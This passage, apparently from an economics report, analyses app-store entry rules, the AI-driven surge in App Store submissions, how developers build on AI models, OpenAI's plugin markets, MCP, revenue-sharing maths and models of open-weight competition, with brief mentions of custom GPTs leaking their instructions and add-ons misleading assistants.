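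The advice to tighten entry rules as a platform ages leaves out the harm to developers who joined under loose rules. They have already spent their money, and a stricter rule can keep them from recovering it, just as an owner can by absorbing their product early. An owner could reduce this harm by announcing the change in advance or by applying it only to new products. It would also do better to decide based on whether new products still find users than on the platform's age, since the theory is about the value of adding another developer, and age is only an indirect measure of that.

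### What a gate keeps out

Reviewers judge new products by rules written for existing ones, so unusual products are most at risk of rejection. A similarity check strict enough to block the clones of *Threes* would probably also have blocked *2048*, a simpler, free descendant that became more popular than the original. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), the head of a small game studio says Apple flagged the studio's games as spam or copies because of generic mechanics or visual style. This is a single anonymous complaint from someone the decisions hurt, but it describes the mistake one would expect automated similarity checks to make.

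Screening can also favour the owner. In March 2026 Apple blocked updates to several apps that let people build software by describing it, including Replit and Vibecode, without a public explanation. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* reports that the rejections cited guideline 2.5.2, which restricts code that changes what an app does after review.

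That rule has a good security reason, since Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 that had changed after approval to defraud people. But the rule also protects Apple's business, because an app that makes other apps lets users get software outside the store, where Apple reviews it and takes its share. Apple's 2010 ban on Flash translation could be read in the same two ways. Because the rule serves both purposes, an outsider can't tell from the rule alone which one motivates Apple. Better evidence would be whether Apple holds its own products to the rule and whether it offers developers a safe way to comply.

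### AI coding tools and the App Store

AI coding tools have cut the minimum cost of an app again, and by far more than the differences between Boudreau's categories. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that 235,800 new apps reached the store in the first quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier. *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (MacStories, 2026) notes that a rival firm, Appfigures, put the increase at 60 percent. Both firms found a surge, but its size is less certain.

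Submissions have risen even faster. Apple's reviewers handled an average of about 175,000 a week in 2025. In October 2026, Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that they had handled 378,000 a week over the previous 12 weeks.

The Next Web reported review waits of seven to 30 days or more in March, compared with the usual one or two. In May, Apple said that its review process had "seamlessly scaled" to the volume, but by October several small and mid-sized game studios were describing waits of weeks. Apple responded that the average was 1.5 days, and 14 hours for minor updates.

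A short average review time is compatible with long waits for some apps, because Apple said that it now gives priority to updates of existing apps. If nine submissions in ten were minor updates that took 14 hours, an overall average of 1.5 days would leave the rest waiting nearly ten days each. One studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no change. The queue has become an entry cost for newcomers, and careful newcomers wait as long as careless ones.

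The same studios said that Google's reviews were as quick as ever. That may be weak evidence about Google's methods, because Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller rise in new apps on Google's store.

Rejections have not kept pace with submissions. 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* gives 7.8 million submissions and 1.9 million rejections in 2024, a rate of nearly 25 percent, compared with 23 percent in 2025. The rate may have fallen because the new submissions were no worse than the old ones, because more of them were routine updates, or because reviewers under pressure let more through. Another possible reason is that AI tools are good at producing apps without crashes or missing features, the problems that review mostly catches. An app without those problems can still be one of dozens of similar habit trackers.

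It is harder to say whether app quality has changed, because nobody in these sources measured it directly. TechSpot reported that downloads rose 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in 2026 so far. Apple's figures show a larger rise for 2025, of about 11 percent, but the number of apps rose by the same proportion, so weekly downloads per app stayed at about 428. Demirer and colleagues also found that early use of new apps was flat. The extra apps therefore look mostly unwanted or unseen, which resembles what Boudreau found about amateurs in 2013. So far there is little sign that they have driven out better apps.

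Demirer and colleagues cite two studies of other markets that give more cause for concern. Reimers and Waldfogel found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Goldberg and Lam found that a surge of new pictures on a stock-image marketplace crowded out incumbents. A generated picture can replace a photographer's more easily than an app built in a weekend can replace an established one. If AI tools start producing apps that compete with the leading ones, Boudreau's reassuring result may no longer hold.

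Apple's $99 fee may now be the largest remaining cost of entry for simple apps. Because it is charged yearly rather than per app, it does little to discourage someone who submits fifty apps. A charge for each new app would discourage mass producers and barely affect a studio that releases one game a year, but it would also deter some of the hobbyists who occasionally and unpredictably produce a success.

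## How outside developers add value to AI models

A game console is of little use without games, so its maker needs outside developers from the start. A chatbot can draft a letter, explain a tax form or write a simple app before any outsider has built on it. Outside developers therefore have to add something to a model that can already attempt the task their product is meant to do, often passably.

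### From a raw model to a contract checker

A lawyer could paste a 40-page supply contract into a chatbot and ask whether it is safe to sign. The answer would probably be sensible but general. The chatbot doesn't know which risks the lawyer's client accepts, it may overlook a clause, and it may answer differently tomorrow. A developer can turn the same model into a contract-checking service by adding several things:

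- Instructions go with every request. They tell the model to look for, say, thirty kinds of clause, to answer in a fixed form, and to report any clause that is missing.
- Private data lets the model compare the contract with the client's own standard terms and with what the client has accepted before.
- Tools let the model search a database of court decisions or fetch an earlier draft.
- Checks catch some of the mistakes. An ordinary program can confirm that every passage the model quotes really appears in the contract, and pass doubtful answers to a person.
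- A user interface puts each comment beside the clause it concerns, where the lawyer can accept or reject it.

All of these depend on knowledge of the trade. For example, someone has to know that a cap on liability means little if the next page exempts data breaches from it. Without that knowledge, a good programmer could build the same software around the wrong thirty clauses.

The checks are worth the trouble because even a low error rate produces many mistakes across thousands of answers. A hypothetical firm that reviews 200 contracts a month for 30 clauses each gets 6,000 answers from the model. If 2 percent are wrong, that is 120 mistakes. Checks that catch three quarters of them leave 30, which a careful lawyer might find.

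### Why models are hard to build on

When an iPhone app requests the phone's location, it gets a pair of coordinates in a known format. Developers who build on an AI model can't count on such predictable output. *Complementor Value Co-Creation in Generative AI Platform Ecosystems* (Heimburg, Schreieck and Wiesche, 2025) examines how developers deal with this on the platform of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and sells access to its models through an API. The paper attributes the difficulty to two properties of generative AI, open-endedness and inscrutability.

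Wessel, Adam and colleagues (2025), who edited the journal issue that carried the study, explain both terms in *Generative AI and its Transformative Value for Digital Platforms*. A model is open-ended because it accepts all sorts of input and produces diverse, unpredictable output. It is inscrutable because nobody can be sure how a given input leads to a given output, and the same input can produce different results. As TU Dortmund's *Publication of a study on the value co-creation of developers* explains, the platform therefore cannot offer developers standardized, reusable services with consistent outputs, so each developer has to create that consistency.

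Heimburg and colleagues found that outside developers add value to AI models by writing system instructions, providing context data, curating users' inputs, and revising the model's outputs. The contract checker does all four. For example, it could curate inputs by replacing the empty text box with a button for each kind of clause, so that lawyers don't have to think of the right question. Roughly speaking, instructions and curated inputs narrow the range of possible outputs, and revision corrects errors in the outputs the model produces.

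The choice among these methods depends on where people use the product. Heimburg and colleagues distinguish embedded complements, such as add-ons inside ChatGPT, from stand-alone ones, such as an app that reaches the model through the API. OpenAI controls the interface of an add-on inside ChatGPT, while developers control the interface of a stand-alone app, which matters most for revising outputs. The developer of a stand-alone contract checker can hold back an answer until it passes the checks. Inside ChatGPT, the model usually writes the final answer, so the developer can check only what the add-on sends to the model.

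### Reaping and differentiating

Heimburg and colleagues also describe two logics behind the developers' work. Under the "reap logic", a developer makes the model's existing abilities usable by structuring how people interact with it, so that results are reliable and consistent. A contract checker built on thirty well-written instructions is an example. Under the "differentiation logic", a developer uses exclusive data or specialized processing to offer something that other developers, or users with a plain chatbot, could not reproduce, such as a contract checker that draws on ten years of a law firm's negotiated terms.

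A developer who only writes instructions for a model is easy to imitate, because a rival can write similar ones in an afternoon. Instructions that corrected one model's fault can also become useless or harmful when the model changes. For example, OpenAI advises developers moving to the GPT-6.2 models to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because the new models already tend to write more concisely.

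The case study is good evidence of how developers work but much weaker evidence of what is profitable. It covers one company's platform and includes ChatGPT's original plugins, which OpenAI closed in 2024. Models can now do more without developers' help, which has probably reduced the value of reaping more than the value of differentiating.

Two papers from 2026 ask what a developer can own that a better model would not replace. Both use a theory that the economist David Teece published in 1986, which holds that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls the other assets needed to sell it. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, for example, but as *Going Headless?* (2026) recounts, the value went to the owners of those assets. The paper argues that firms selling specialist AI products should look for such assets in accountability:

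- the sign-off of a licensed professional, whose name goes on the conclusion
- a regulated workflow, such as an audit procedure, that defines what the model's output means
- a trail of evidence that would satisfy a court or a regulator
- the official records against which someone must reconcile the output

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) explains why these assets matter more now. General-purpose models can approximate classification, summarizing, drafting and first-pass reasoning, so a firm can hardly keep those abilities to itself. A lawyer who takes responsibility for a contract review is harder to copy. Both papers are mainly theoretical, and the argument leaves out most hobbyists, who have no licences or private records. If the argument is right, the most secure developers on AI models will often be established firms in regulated trades, and less often the unexpected newcomers Zittrain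 had in mind.

### OpenAI's add-on markets

OpenAI has tried several times to build a market for embedded complements, and has now used the word "plugin" for two different products.

| Add-on | Opened | What the developer supplies | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plugins | March 2023 | A description of an outside service's API | OpenAI closed them in April 2024 |
| Custom GPTs | November 2023, with a store in January 2024 | Instructions, files and optional links to other services | OpenAI is replacing them with the new plugins |
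| Apps in ChatGPT | October 2025, with submissions from December 2025 | A connection to a service, with an optional interface | OpenAI merged them into the new plugins in July 2026 |
| New plugins | July 2026 | Connections, written instructions and optional full-screen apps | Current |

The original plugins let ChatGPT reach services such as travel sites, but users had to pick them before starting a conversation. Custom GPTs were much easier to make, since anyone with a paid account could write instructions, upload files and publish the result without coding. OpenAI counted more than 3 million when its store opened, though most were presumably private. It promised to pay American builders based on how much their GPTs were used.

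Apps brought outside services back to ChatGPT, now in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) gives ordering groceries and searching for an apartment as examples. OpenAI reviews each submission before listing it, much as Apple does. According to *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*, by the software vendor Alpic, OpenAI then combined the app directory with the plugins for Codex, its coding agent.

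At its developer conference on September 29, 2026, OpenAI added "plugin extensions", which are full apps that open inside ChatGPT. Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that they come with a directory and automatic recommendations during conversations. Adobe and other companies will offer their software this way, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026).

VentureBeat put the potential audience at more than 800 million when submissions opened, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and only some of its users use add-ons. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many do, or what the developers earn. Many of the developers may not need a payment from OpenAI. A grocer whose app takes an order earns money on the groceries, as sellers of physical goods do on the iPhone, but the maker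 of a writing assistant has nothing else to sell.

Makers of custom GPTs have also had to adapt to changes. By August 2026, OpenAI no longer let personal accounts create new ones, though existing ones still worked. For affected corporate customers, Pickaxe, which sells another way to publish AI assistants, gives September 11 as the date for notifying administrators and September 25 as the cutoff for creating new custom GPTs. That two-week notice is much shorter than SAP's roadmap of 18 to 24 months. But a custom GPT is mostly text and files, so moving one should take far less work than rewriting a business application.

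### The Model Context Protocol

The new plugins connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to tools and data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Before that, a firm that wanted its service to work with five assistants usually had to write five connectors, so 200 services could require 1,000. With MCP, each service and each assistant needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 205 implementations.

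A project-planning company might use the standard like this:

1. The company runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs, such as "create a task" with a title and a date.
2. An assistant connects to the server and reads the list.
3. A user asks the assistant to plan a product launch. The model chooses a tool from the list and fills in the inputs.
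4. The assistant's software sends the request to the server, which creates the task and returns the result.
5. The model uses the result in its answer, or to choose another tool.

The model reads the tool descriptions, so the developer's wording affects what it does. OpenAI has also made ChatGPT read general instructions from the server, which can explain how the server's tools work together.

In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on budgets and members, while the protocol's maintainers decide technical questions after public proposals. Competing platform owners therefore share a boundary resource that none of them controls alone. Boudreau described this kind of openness as giving up control, though here it applies only to the connection,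 not to the models.

MCP makes multihoming easier, because a company can offer much the same server to users of ChatGPT and Claude. That should encourage developers to invest, since no single platform owner can take away their whole audience. Having the same servers on both assistants also gives users less reason to prefer either one.

Platform owners still control which developers reach their users. OpenAI's rules decide which plugins enter its directory, and its software decides which ones ChatGPT recommends. Some functions, such as letting a plugin open files from the user's ChatGPT library, work only in ChatGPT, so developers who rely on them have to write something different for a rival assistant. OpenAI can also influence the MCP standard by adopting proposed features early. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*, a Chinese news article, that OpenAI is adding support for a proposed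 MCP feature that lets an outside event, such as a new task on a project board, start work in ChatGPT. MCP's maintainers would find it hard to reject a proposal that already works for a billion people.

### Copies, abandoned add-ons and security flaws

Most of the measurements of add-on quality concern custom GPTs. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) counted nearly 9,000 in a 5 percent sample after one month and about 12,500 after two. If the sample was representative, about 250,000 were public by then. Growth fell by more than half in the second month and slowed again after January 19, 2024, nine days after the store opened. The study suggests that the early excitement had faded and that developers also had less incentive because they had no way to earn money.

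*A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) tracked custom GPTs on two independent listing sites from January to October 2024. The number of apps and makers grew quickly until May and then levelled off, and only 25 percent of the apps ever received an update. This resembles the loss of incentive that Boudreau found in pocket-computer software, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI improved the model underneath every custom GPT, so an app could get better without an update from its maker.

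Custom GPTs were easy to copy because they consist largely of their instructions, which people could often get them to reveal. *A First Look at GPT Apps* extracted the instructions of most of the apps it examined and linked this to a good deal of plagiarism. Copying a custom GPT could take minutes, whereas the clones of *Threes* took six days and some programming. The original developer has little protection unless the product depends on something besides its instructions, which again favours developers who differentiate.

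Good custom GPTs were also hard to find. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) notes that OpenAI's store had no complete list and that its search showed only 12 more results at a time. Several independent sites began listing custom GPTs, and *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) compared three of them with the official store. As in the App Store, developers gain less from making a good product when users have trouble finding it.

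The 2025 study also found that the great majority of the custom GPTs it tested lacked adequate protection against misuse. They inherited many of their weaknesses from OpenAI's own models, though some makers' additions made these worse.

Custom GPTs are an extreme test of the generativity tension. They cost almost nothing to make, earned their makers almost nothing, and were easy to copy. The current plugins are probably better because they usually need a working service behind them and must pass review. Nobody seems to have measured that yet, and even good reviewers can't know whether a developer will still maintain a plugin next year.

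### Does a poor add-on harm the model?

Cennamo and Santaló's argument about reputation depends on users blaming the whole platform for one bad product. This seems unlikely for a stand-alone product built on an AI model. A lawyer whose contract checker misses a clause will blame the company that sold it. Other developers choosing a model can test it for a few dollars, so they have little need to judge it by what others have built. It is therefore hard for a developer to free ride on the model's reputation, and the product has to sell on the developer's own.

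OpenAI is much more exposed to blame for bad add-ons in ChatGPT. ChatGPT presents an add-on's information in its own words, so a user who gets the wrong train time may not know which company supplied it. Automatic recommendations add to the risk, because a user who follows one has taken OpenAI's advice. But a disappointed user usually loses a minute rather than $50, and can keep using ChatGPT without any add-ons. ChatGPT itself provides most of the value, so a bad add-on gives people little reason to leave.

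ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users when custom GPTs appeared in November 2023, and it has since grown roughly twelvefold, even though its store was full of abandoned and copied add-ons. That growth is weak evidence that the add-ons did no harm, since the models improved enormously over the same period and could have hidden a modest loss of users. It is better evidence that the indirect network effect was unimportant, because users kept arriving while the add-on market was doing badly.

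Access to private information may be a more serious problem than low quality. A bad racing game can't read another game's files, but an AI assistant may have permission to use someone's email, calendar and company documents, and text that reaches it through one careless add-on can mislead it about what to do with them. One insecure add-on could therefore harm the users of several good ones. If that happened often, people would probably stop connecting anything to the assistant, which would hurt every developer. I expect the tension to appear first as this loss of trust.

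### Every use costs the owner money

A console maker earns royalties on games and pays almost nothing for each extra hour of play, because the games run on hardware the player has already bought. An AI model usually runs on its owner's computers, and each request uses computing power, so a popular add-on can lose the platform money.

This also changes the cost of quality. A studio pays once to make a game well and spreads the expense over all its buyers. The contract checker might have the model review each answer, which could double its computing bill. That extra cost per contract stays roughly the same whether the firm has ten customers or ten thousand, so a larger audience does less to encourage careful work.

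Most model owners handle the expense by charging developers for each request. Tchuente Mondjo (2026), in *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure*, compares this to buying gasoline and objects that it puts all the risk on the developer, who pays every month while still looking for users. The paper instead proposes giving developers free access to the model in return for a percentage of what their users pay, collected through the owner's payment system. Similarly, YouTube keeps about 45 percent of advertising revenue.

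The paper's worked example shows how computing costs affect the best percentage. A developer chooses an amount of effort, *e*, which brings in revenue of *e* and causes *e* requests. The effort costs the developer *e*²/2. If the owner takes a share *s* of revenue, the developer's profit is

(1 − s)e − e²/2

which is highest when e = 1 − s. A bigger share for the owner means less effort. If each request costs the owner *c*, its profit is

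se − ce = (1 − s)(s − c)

and this is highest when s = (1 + c)/2.

| Computing cost per dollar of revenue (c) | Owner's best share (s) | Developer's effort | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $0.20 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| $0.40 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

When computing costs rise, the owner takes a larger share of revenue and the developer works less. The example's percentages are too high to take literally, because it has only one developer, who has no other platform to use. Tchuente Mondjo suggests 20 to 30 percent in practice. In the example, an owner who took 30 percent when computing cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue would lose money on every request. The paper also states, without deriving it, that in a more general version the owner takes a higher share when computing is cheap, which contradicts the example.

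Charging for requests would produce the same figures here. If the owner took no share and charged a price *w* per request, the developer would choose e = 1 − w, and the owner would earn (1 − w)(w − c). The two methods differ only when requests and revenue don't rise together, which will often be the case. Suppose a contract checker earns $2 per contract and uses 40 cents of computing. With a 30 percent share, the owner receives 60 cents, 20 cents more than the computing costs. A free homework helper that uses the same amount of computing costs the owner 40 cents and brings in no revenue. Free access would attract many such products, so an owner who relied on revenue sharing would need usage limits or some way of choosing whom to admit.

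Charging per request has the opposite drawback of making popular free products expensive for their makers. If each use costs a cent and a million people use a hobbyist's app ten times a month, the hobbyist owes $100,000 a month. On the App Store, a simple free app costs its maker $99 a year however many people download it. Boudreau's amateurs could therefore afford an unexpected hit, but if they paid per request, they would have to charge for the app, limit its use or take it down.

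OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, corporate plans and usage-based API fees as sources of revenue, and reports that advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August 2026. When someone uses an add-on inside ChatGPT, their subscription or the advertising helps pay to run the model, while the developer pays to run the connected service.

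In September 2026 OpenAI extended this arrangement beyond its own product. Plus and Pro subscribers can use their allowance in other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners, according to Shipper. Corporate customers can also spend part of the money already committed to OpenAI on approved partners' software. A developer in the subscription scheme could let a heavy user run the second check on every contract without paying for the computing. But the customer has a reason to keep paying OpenAI, and a developer who switched to another company's model would have to pay for the computing again.

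## Paid access or downloadable weights

The owner of an AI model can change the terms of its API at any time, but it can't recall weights that developers have already downloaded. Many owners choose something between paid access and open weights, because more openness gives outsiders more to build with but leaves the owner less to sell.

### Degrees of openness

| What the owner provides | What a developer can do | What the owner gives up |
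|---|---|---|
| A paid API with documentation | Send requests, write instructions and connect private data | Know-how about getting good results, which rivals can read too |
| Tuning through the API | Also train an adjusted version, which stays on the owner's computers | Some say over how the model behaves |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Run, inspect and change the model on any suitable machine, within the licence's conditions | The power to observe, charge for or stop each use |
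| Weights under a permissive licence | Also sell the model, or a modified version of it, with few conditions | The legal right to keep other firms from selling the same model |
| Weights with the training data and code | Also retrace how the model learned, and train a similar one | Much of the recipe for its next model |

Tuning, or fine-tuning, means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. The maker of a contract checker might supply several thousand clauses that lawyers have marked as safe or risky. A developer who tunes a model through an API can use the improved model but never receives a copy of it.

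Licences matter a good deal once a model's weights are released. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Meta's own licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, while DeepSeek used the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use. More than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news report.

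Few owners go as far as the last row. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the usual definition of open source requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

An owner can give away a model and still charge for running it. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, released Qwen3-32B under a permissive licence and also sells tuning and hosting for it. A firm without suitable computers or specialist staff may prefer to pay for these services. But other hosting companies can offer the same model, which limits what Alibaba can charge.

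### How openness can help a rival

In Parker and Van Alstyne's model, an owner that opens its platform loses sales of the part it gives away. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, examine a cost that comes later, which is that openness can make it easier for developers to leave. The version of November 2026 has an incumbent, which owns the first AI model, an entrant, which owns a rival one, and an outside developer, which the paper calls the "deployer". Events unfold over two periods:

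1. The incumbent sets a fee for each unit of use, which can be high or low, and decides how open to make its model.
2. The developer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. A better product gets more use.
3. The entrant offers its own model at the low fee. The developer picks one of the two models and adapts it for the second period.

Adapting a model can mean anything from rewriting its instructions to fine-tuning it, and much of the cost is skilled work. Xu and colleagues cite a project on choosing news headlines in which two hours of fine-tuning cost about $3 in computing but took considerable engineering effort.

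| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Quality of the developer's product, which also equals how much people use it | The developer chooses |
| η (eta) | Openness of an AI model | The owner chooses, from 0 to 1.5 |
| w | Fee the developer pays for each unit of use | 2.50 or 0.50 |
| θ (theta) | The developer's revenue from each unit of use | 5 |
| c | Scale of adaptation costs | 1 |
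| k | How strongly experience with the incumbent's model lowers the later cost of adapting it | Varies |

In the first period, adapting the incumbent's model costs the developer

cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

The cost of adapting a model rises with the square of quality, so each improvement costs more than the last. Greater openness divides that cost by a larger number. With η₁ at 1.5, adapting a fully open model costs 40 percent as much as adapting a closed one to the same quality.

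The cost in the second period depends on which model the developer uses:

- staying with the incumbent: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- switching to the entrant: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Here η₂ is the openness of whichever model the developer picks. Both owners choose full openness in the second period because no later period follows in which it could hurt them, so the η₂ term is the same on both sides.

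The term kQ₁ represents what the developer has learned about one model. For example, the makers of a contract checker discover over months which clauses the model misreads and which instructions correct it. If that knowledge doesn't work on another model, the developer has a reason to stay. Xu and colleagues call this learning-based lock-in, because the developer is free to leave but would have to learn another model.

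The term η₁ in the cost of switching represents what everybody has learned from the incumbent's openness. For example, DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the two share an architecture. A developer that had fine-tuned the Qwen model could therefore keep its training software and much of its data preparation and testing when it moved to DeepSeek's, so Alibaba's openness lowered the cost of switching.

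The incumbent has to match the entrant's low fee to have any chance of keeping the developer, within the range of k that Xu and colleagues study. The fees and second-period openness are then equal, and the developer stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The incumbent's difficulty is that more openness now raises the right side of this inequality faster than the left. The left side rises because openness brings a better product, more use, more fees and more experience. A lower fee raises only the left side, because the developer keeps more of its revenue and does more work, while the entrant learns nothing new.

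### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

In the first period the developer earns (θ − w₁)Q₁ and pays the adaptation cost. Its profit is highest when

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

Putting this into the condition for staying gives the most openness the incumbent can allow without losing the developer:

η₁ = k(θ − w₁) / [2c − k(θ − w₁)]

At a given fee, the incumbent's profit rises with openness until the developer leaves. So it should either go up to this limit or give up on keeping the developer and open its model completely. That leaves three strategies worth comparing:

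- Harvest combines the high fee with full openness. The incumbent earns what it can in the first period and lets the developer go.
- Defend keeps the high fee but restricts openness to the limit at that fee, so that the developer stays.
- Dominate combines the low fee with partial openness. The low fee encourages use, the use builds experience, and the experience lets the incumbent be more open without losing the developer.

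In the second period the incumbent charges the low fee if it has kept the developer and earns nothing if it hasn't. The paper's illustrative values give these results:

| Strength of learning (k) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Best openness | Best fee | First-period quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
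| 0.23 | 7.81 | 8.33 | 8.16 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 5.14 |

When k is 0.10, the incumbent could keep the developer at the high fee only by cutting openness to about 0.14. That would reduce use too much in the first period, so the incumbent harvests instead. Defend becomes the better choice when k reaches 0.192, and openness drops from 1.50 to about 0.32, which makes the developer's product worse. Openness then rises slowly as learning strengthens. It jumps when k reaches 0.237, because the incumbent now gains more from an experienced developer than it loses by cutting the fee.

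The fall and rise occur across markets with different values of k, not over time as one company closes its model and reopens it. The value of k would be low for a product that treats models as interchangeable, such as one that summarizes short emails, and higher for a coding assistant whose makers have tuned their tests and workflow to one family of models.

Harvest seems unlikely to work with downloadable weights, because a developer would have little reason to pay a high fee for a model it can run itself or rent from a cheaper host. Xu and colleagues leave out self-hosting and competing hosts, and treat the fee as payment for a service the developer has already decided to buy. Their results therefore apply better to owners who vary their documentation, tuning tools and interfaces than to an owner deciding whether to publish its weights. An owner that published its weights might lose much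 of its first-period revenue as well as the developer's later business.

The theory also assumes that the developer considers only the current period. A more cautious developer might hold back from adapting the first model to avoid becoming dependent on it, or might use several models at once, as the coding tool Cursor does.

### The openness trap

Suppose a government requires every owner to make its model fully open. An incumbent that would have harvested is unaffected, because its model is already fully open. An incumbent that would have defended must open its model fully but charges the same high fee in the first period, so the developer's product improves in both periods.

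Under Dominate, the requirement also changes the fee. The incumbent had charged a low fee to build up the developer's experience and keep its business. Full openness makes the entrant so attractive that the developer will leave anyway, so the incumbent has no reason to keep the fee low. It switches to Harvest. When k is 0.26, the result looks like this:

| | Incumbent chooses freely | Government requires full openness |
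|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First-period fee | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| First-period quality | 5.42 | 3.13 |
| Second-period quality | 13.55 | 14.06 |
| First-period welfare | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Second-period welfare | 129.1 | 137.5 |
| Total welfare | about 159 | about 154 |

Welfare here is the sum of both owners' profits, the developer's profit and the benefit to users. In the first period, the higher fee does more harm than the small increase in openness does good. Welfare improves in the second period because the developer can adapt the entrant's model more cheaply, but not by enough to offset the first-period loss. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The entrant gains about 7 from the requirement, while the incumbent, the developer and the users are all worse off.

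With these values, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the paper studies, and it lowers total welfare by at most about 9 percent. When k is 0.20 and the incumbent would have defended, the same requirement raises welfare from about 56 to 154. The values are invented, so these results don't predict what a real law would do, but most of the paper's own example doesn't support a general case against openness requirements.

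The trap also disappears if enough of the developer's experience carries over to another model. Xu and colleagues model this by dividing the switching cost by a further factor, 1 + k̂Q₁, where k̂ measures how strongly experience with the incumbent's model lowers the cost of adapting the entrant's. The developer is then harder to keep, so the incumbent has less to gain from Dominate. The developer also keeps more of the benefit of its experience when a requirement leads it to switch. In their example, the trap vanishes once k̂ exceeds about 0.0048, roughly a fiftieth of the k at which the trap occurs.

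That is very little transfer. For a contract checker, the list of clauses, the test contracts and the lawyers' corrections would mostly work with any model, but instructions that compensate for one model's quirks would not. I expect k̂ to be well above 0.0048 for most products, though nobody seems to have measured it. Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment in which teams get different amounts of practice with one model, then adapt either that model or an unfamiliar one to the same standard. The drop in the cost of adapting the unfamiliar model as practice increases would show how much experience carries over.

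Experience with one family of models can also lose value when its owner releases a new version. For example, OpenAI advises revisiting old instructions for its GPT-6.2 models. This loss would lower k itself and make Harvest more likely.

Other changes to the assumptions also weaken the trap. In the same example, it disappears if the incumbent's disclosures help with the entrant's model no more than two-thirds as much as with the incumbent's own. If the entrant must pay a fairly large sum to enter the market, the incumbent can use restricted openness to keep it out and charge the high fee in both periods. Requiring full openness then lets the entrant in and raises welfare.

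### Mergers and subsidies

A company that owns both the AI model and the product built on it pays no fee to use the model. Databricks, a data software company, bought the model developer MosaicML in 2023 partly to bring model and product development together. Xu and colleagues assume that such a company uses only its own model. Under that assumption, it puts more work into adaptation in the first period but can't switch to a better alternative in the second.

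In the example, when k is 0.10, the quality of the merged company's second-period product is 10.2, compared with 14.1 if the two firms had stayed separate and the developer had switched. When k is 0.25, the merged company's quality is 16.0 instead of 12.9. So a merger can benefit users when learning is strong and hurt them when it is weak. Letting the merged company use the rival's model for some of its work reduces the harm.

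A subsidy for using AI models can also leave developers paying more. If the low fee is 0.80 and the government pays the developer 0.50 for each unit of use, then for values of k between about 0.180 and 0.187 the subsidy leads the incumbent to switch from Dominate to Defend. The fee rises from 0.80 to 2.50, so the developer pays 2.00 even after the subsidy, and the model becomes less open. At other values of k, the subsidy can help everyone in the market, not counting the cost to taxpayers.

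### Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss

Alibaba's Qwen is the largest example of outsiders building on open weights. Hugging Face, the main site where people share AI models, counted 151,448 published derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, according to Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times as many as Llama had, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the number had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000, perhaps because it counted other sites too.

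A derivative may be a fine-tuned model, a compressed copy that fits on a laptop, or an adapter, which is a small file of changes that users load alongside the original. Roughly seven in ten Qwen derivatives are adapters, which are easy to make. Most people who publish models find few users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's figures, reports that 85.6 percent of models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5 percent account for 99.2 percent of downloads. The amateurs' apps that Boudreau studied showed a similar pattern.

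Unpopular derivatives of Qwen cost Alibaba almost nothing, because they run on other people's computers and don't fill up a store that Alibaba has to maintain. Open weights therefore remove much of the expense that a chatbot's owner bears when a free add-on becomes popular. They also remove the owner's usual ways of earning money, since a company that runs Qwen on its own machines pays Alibaba nothing.

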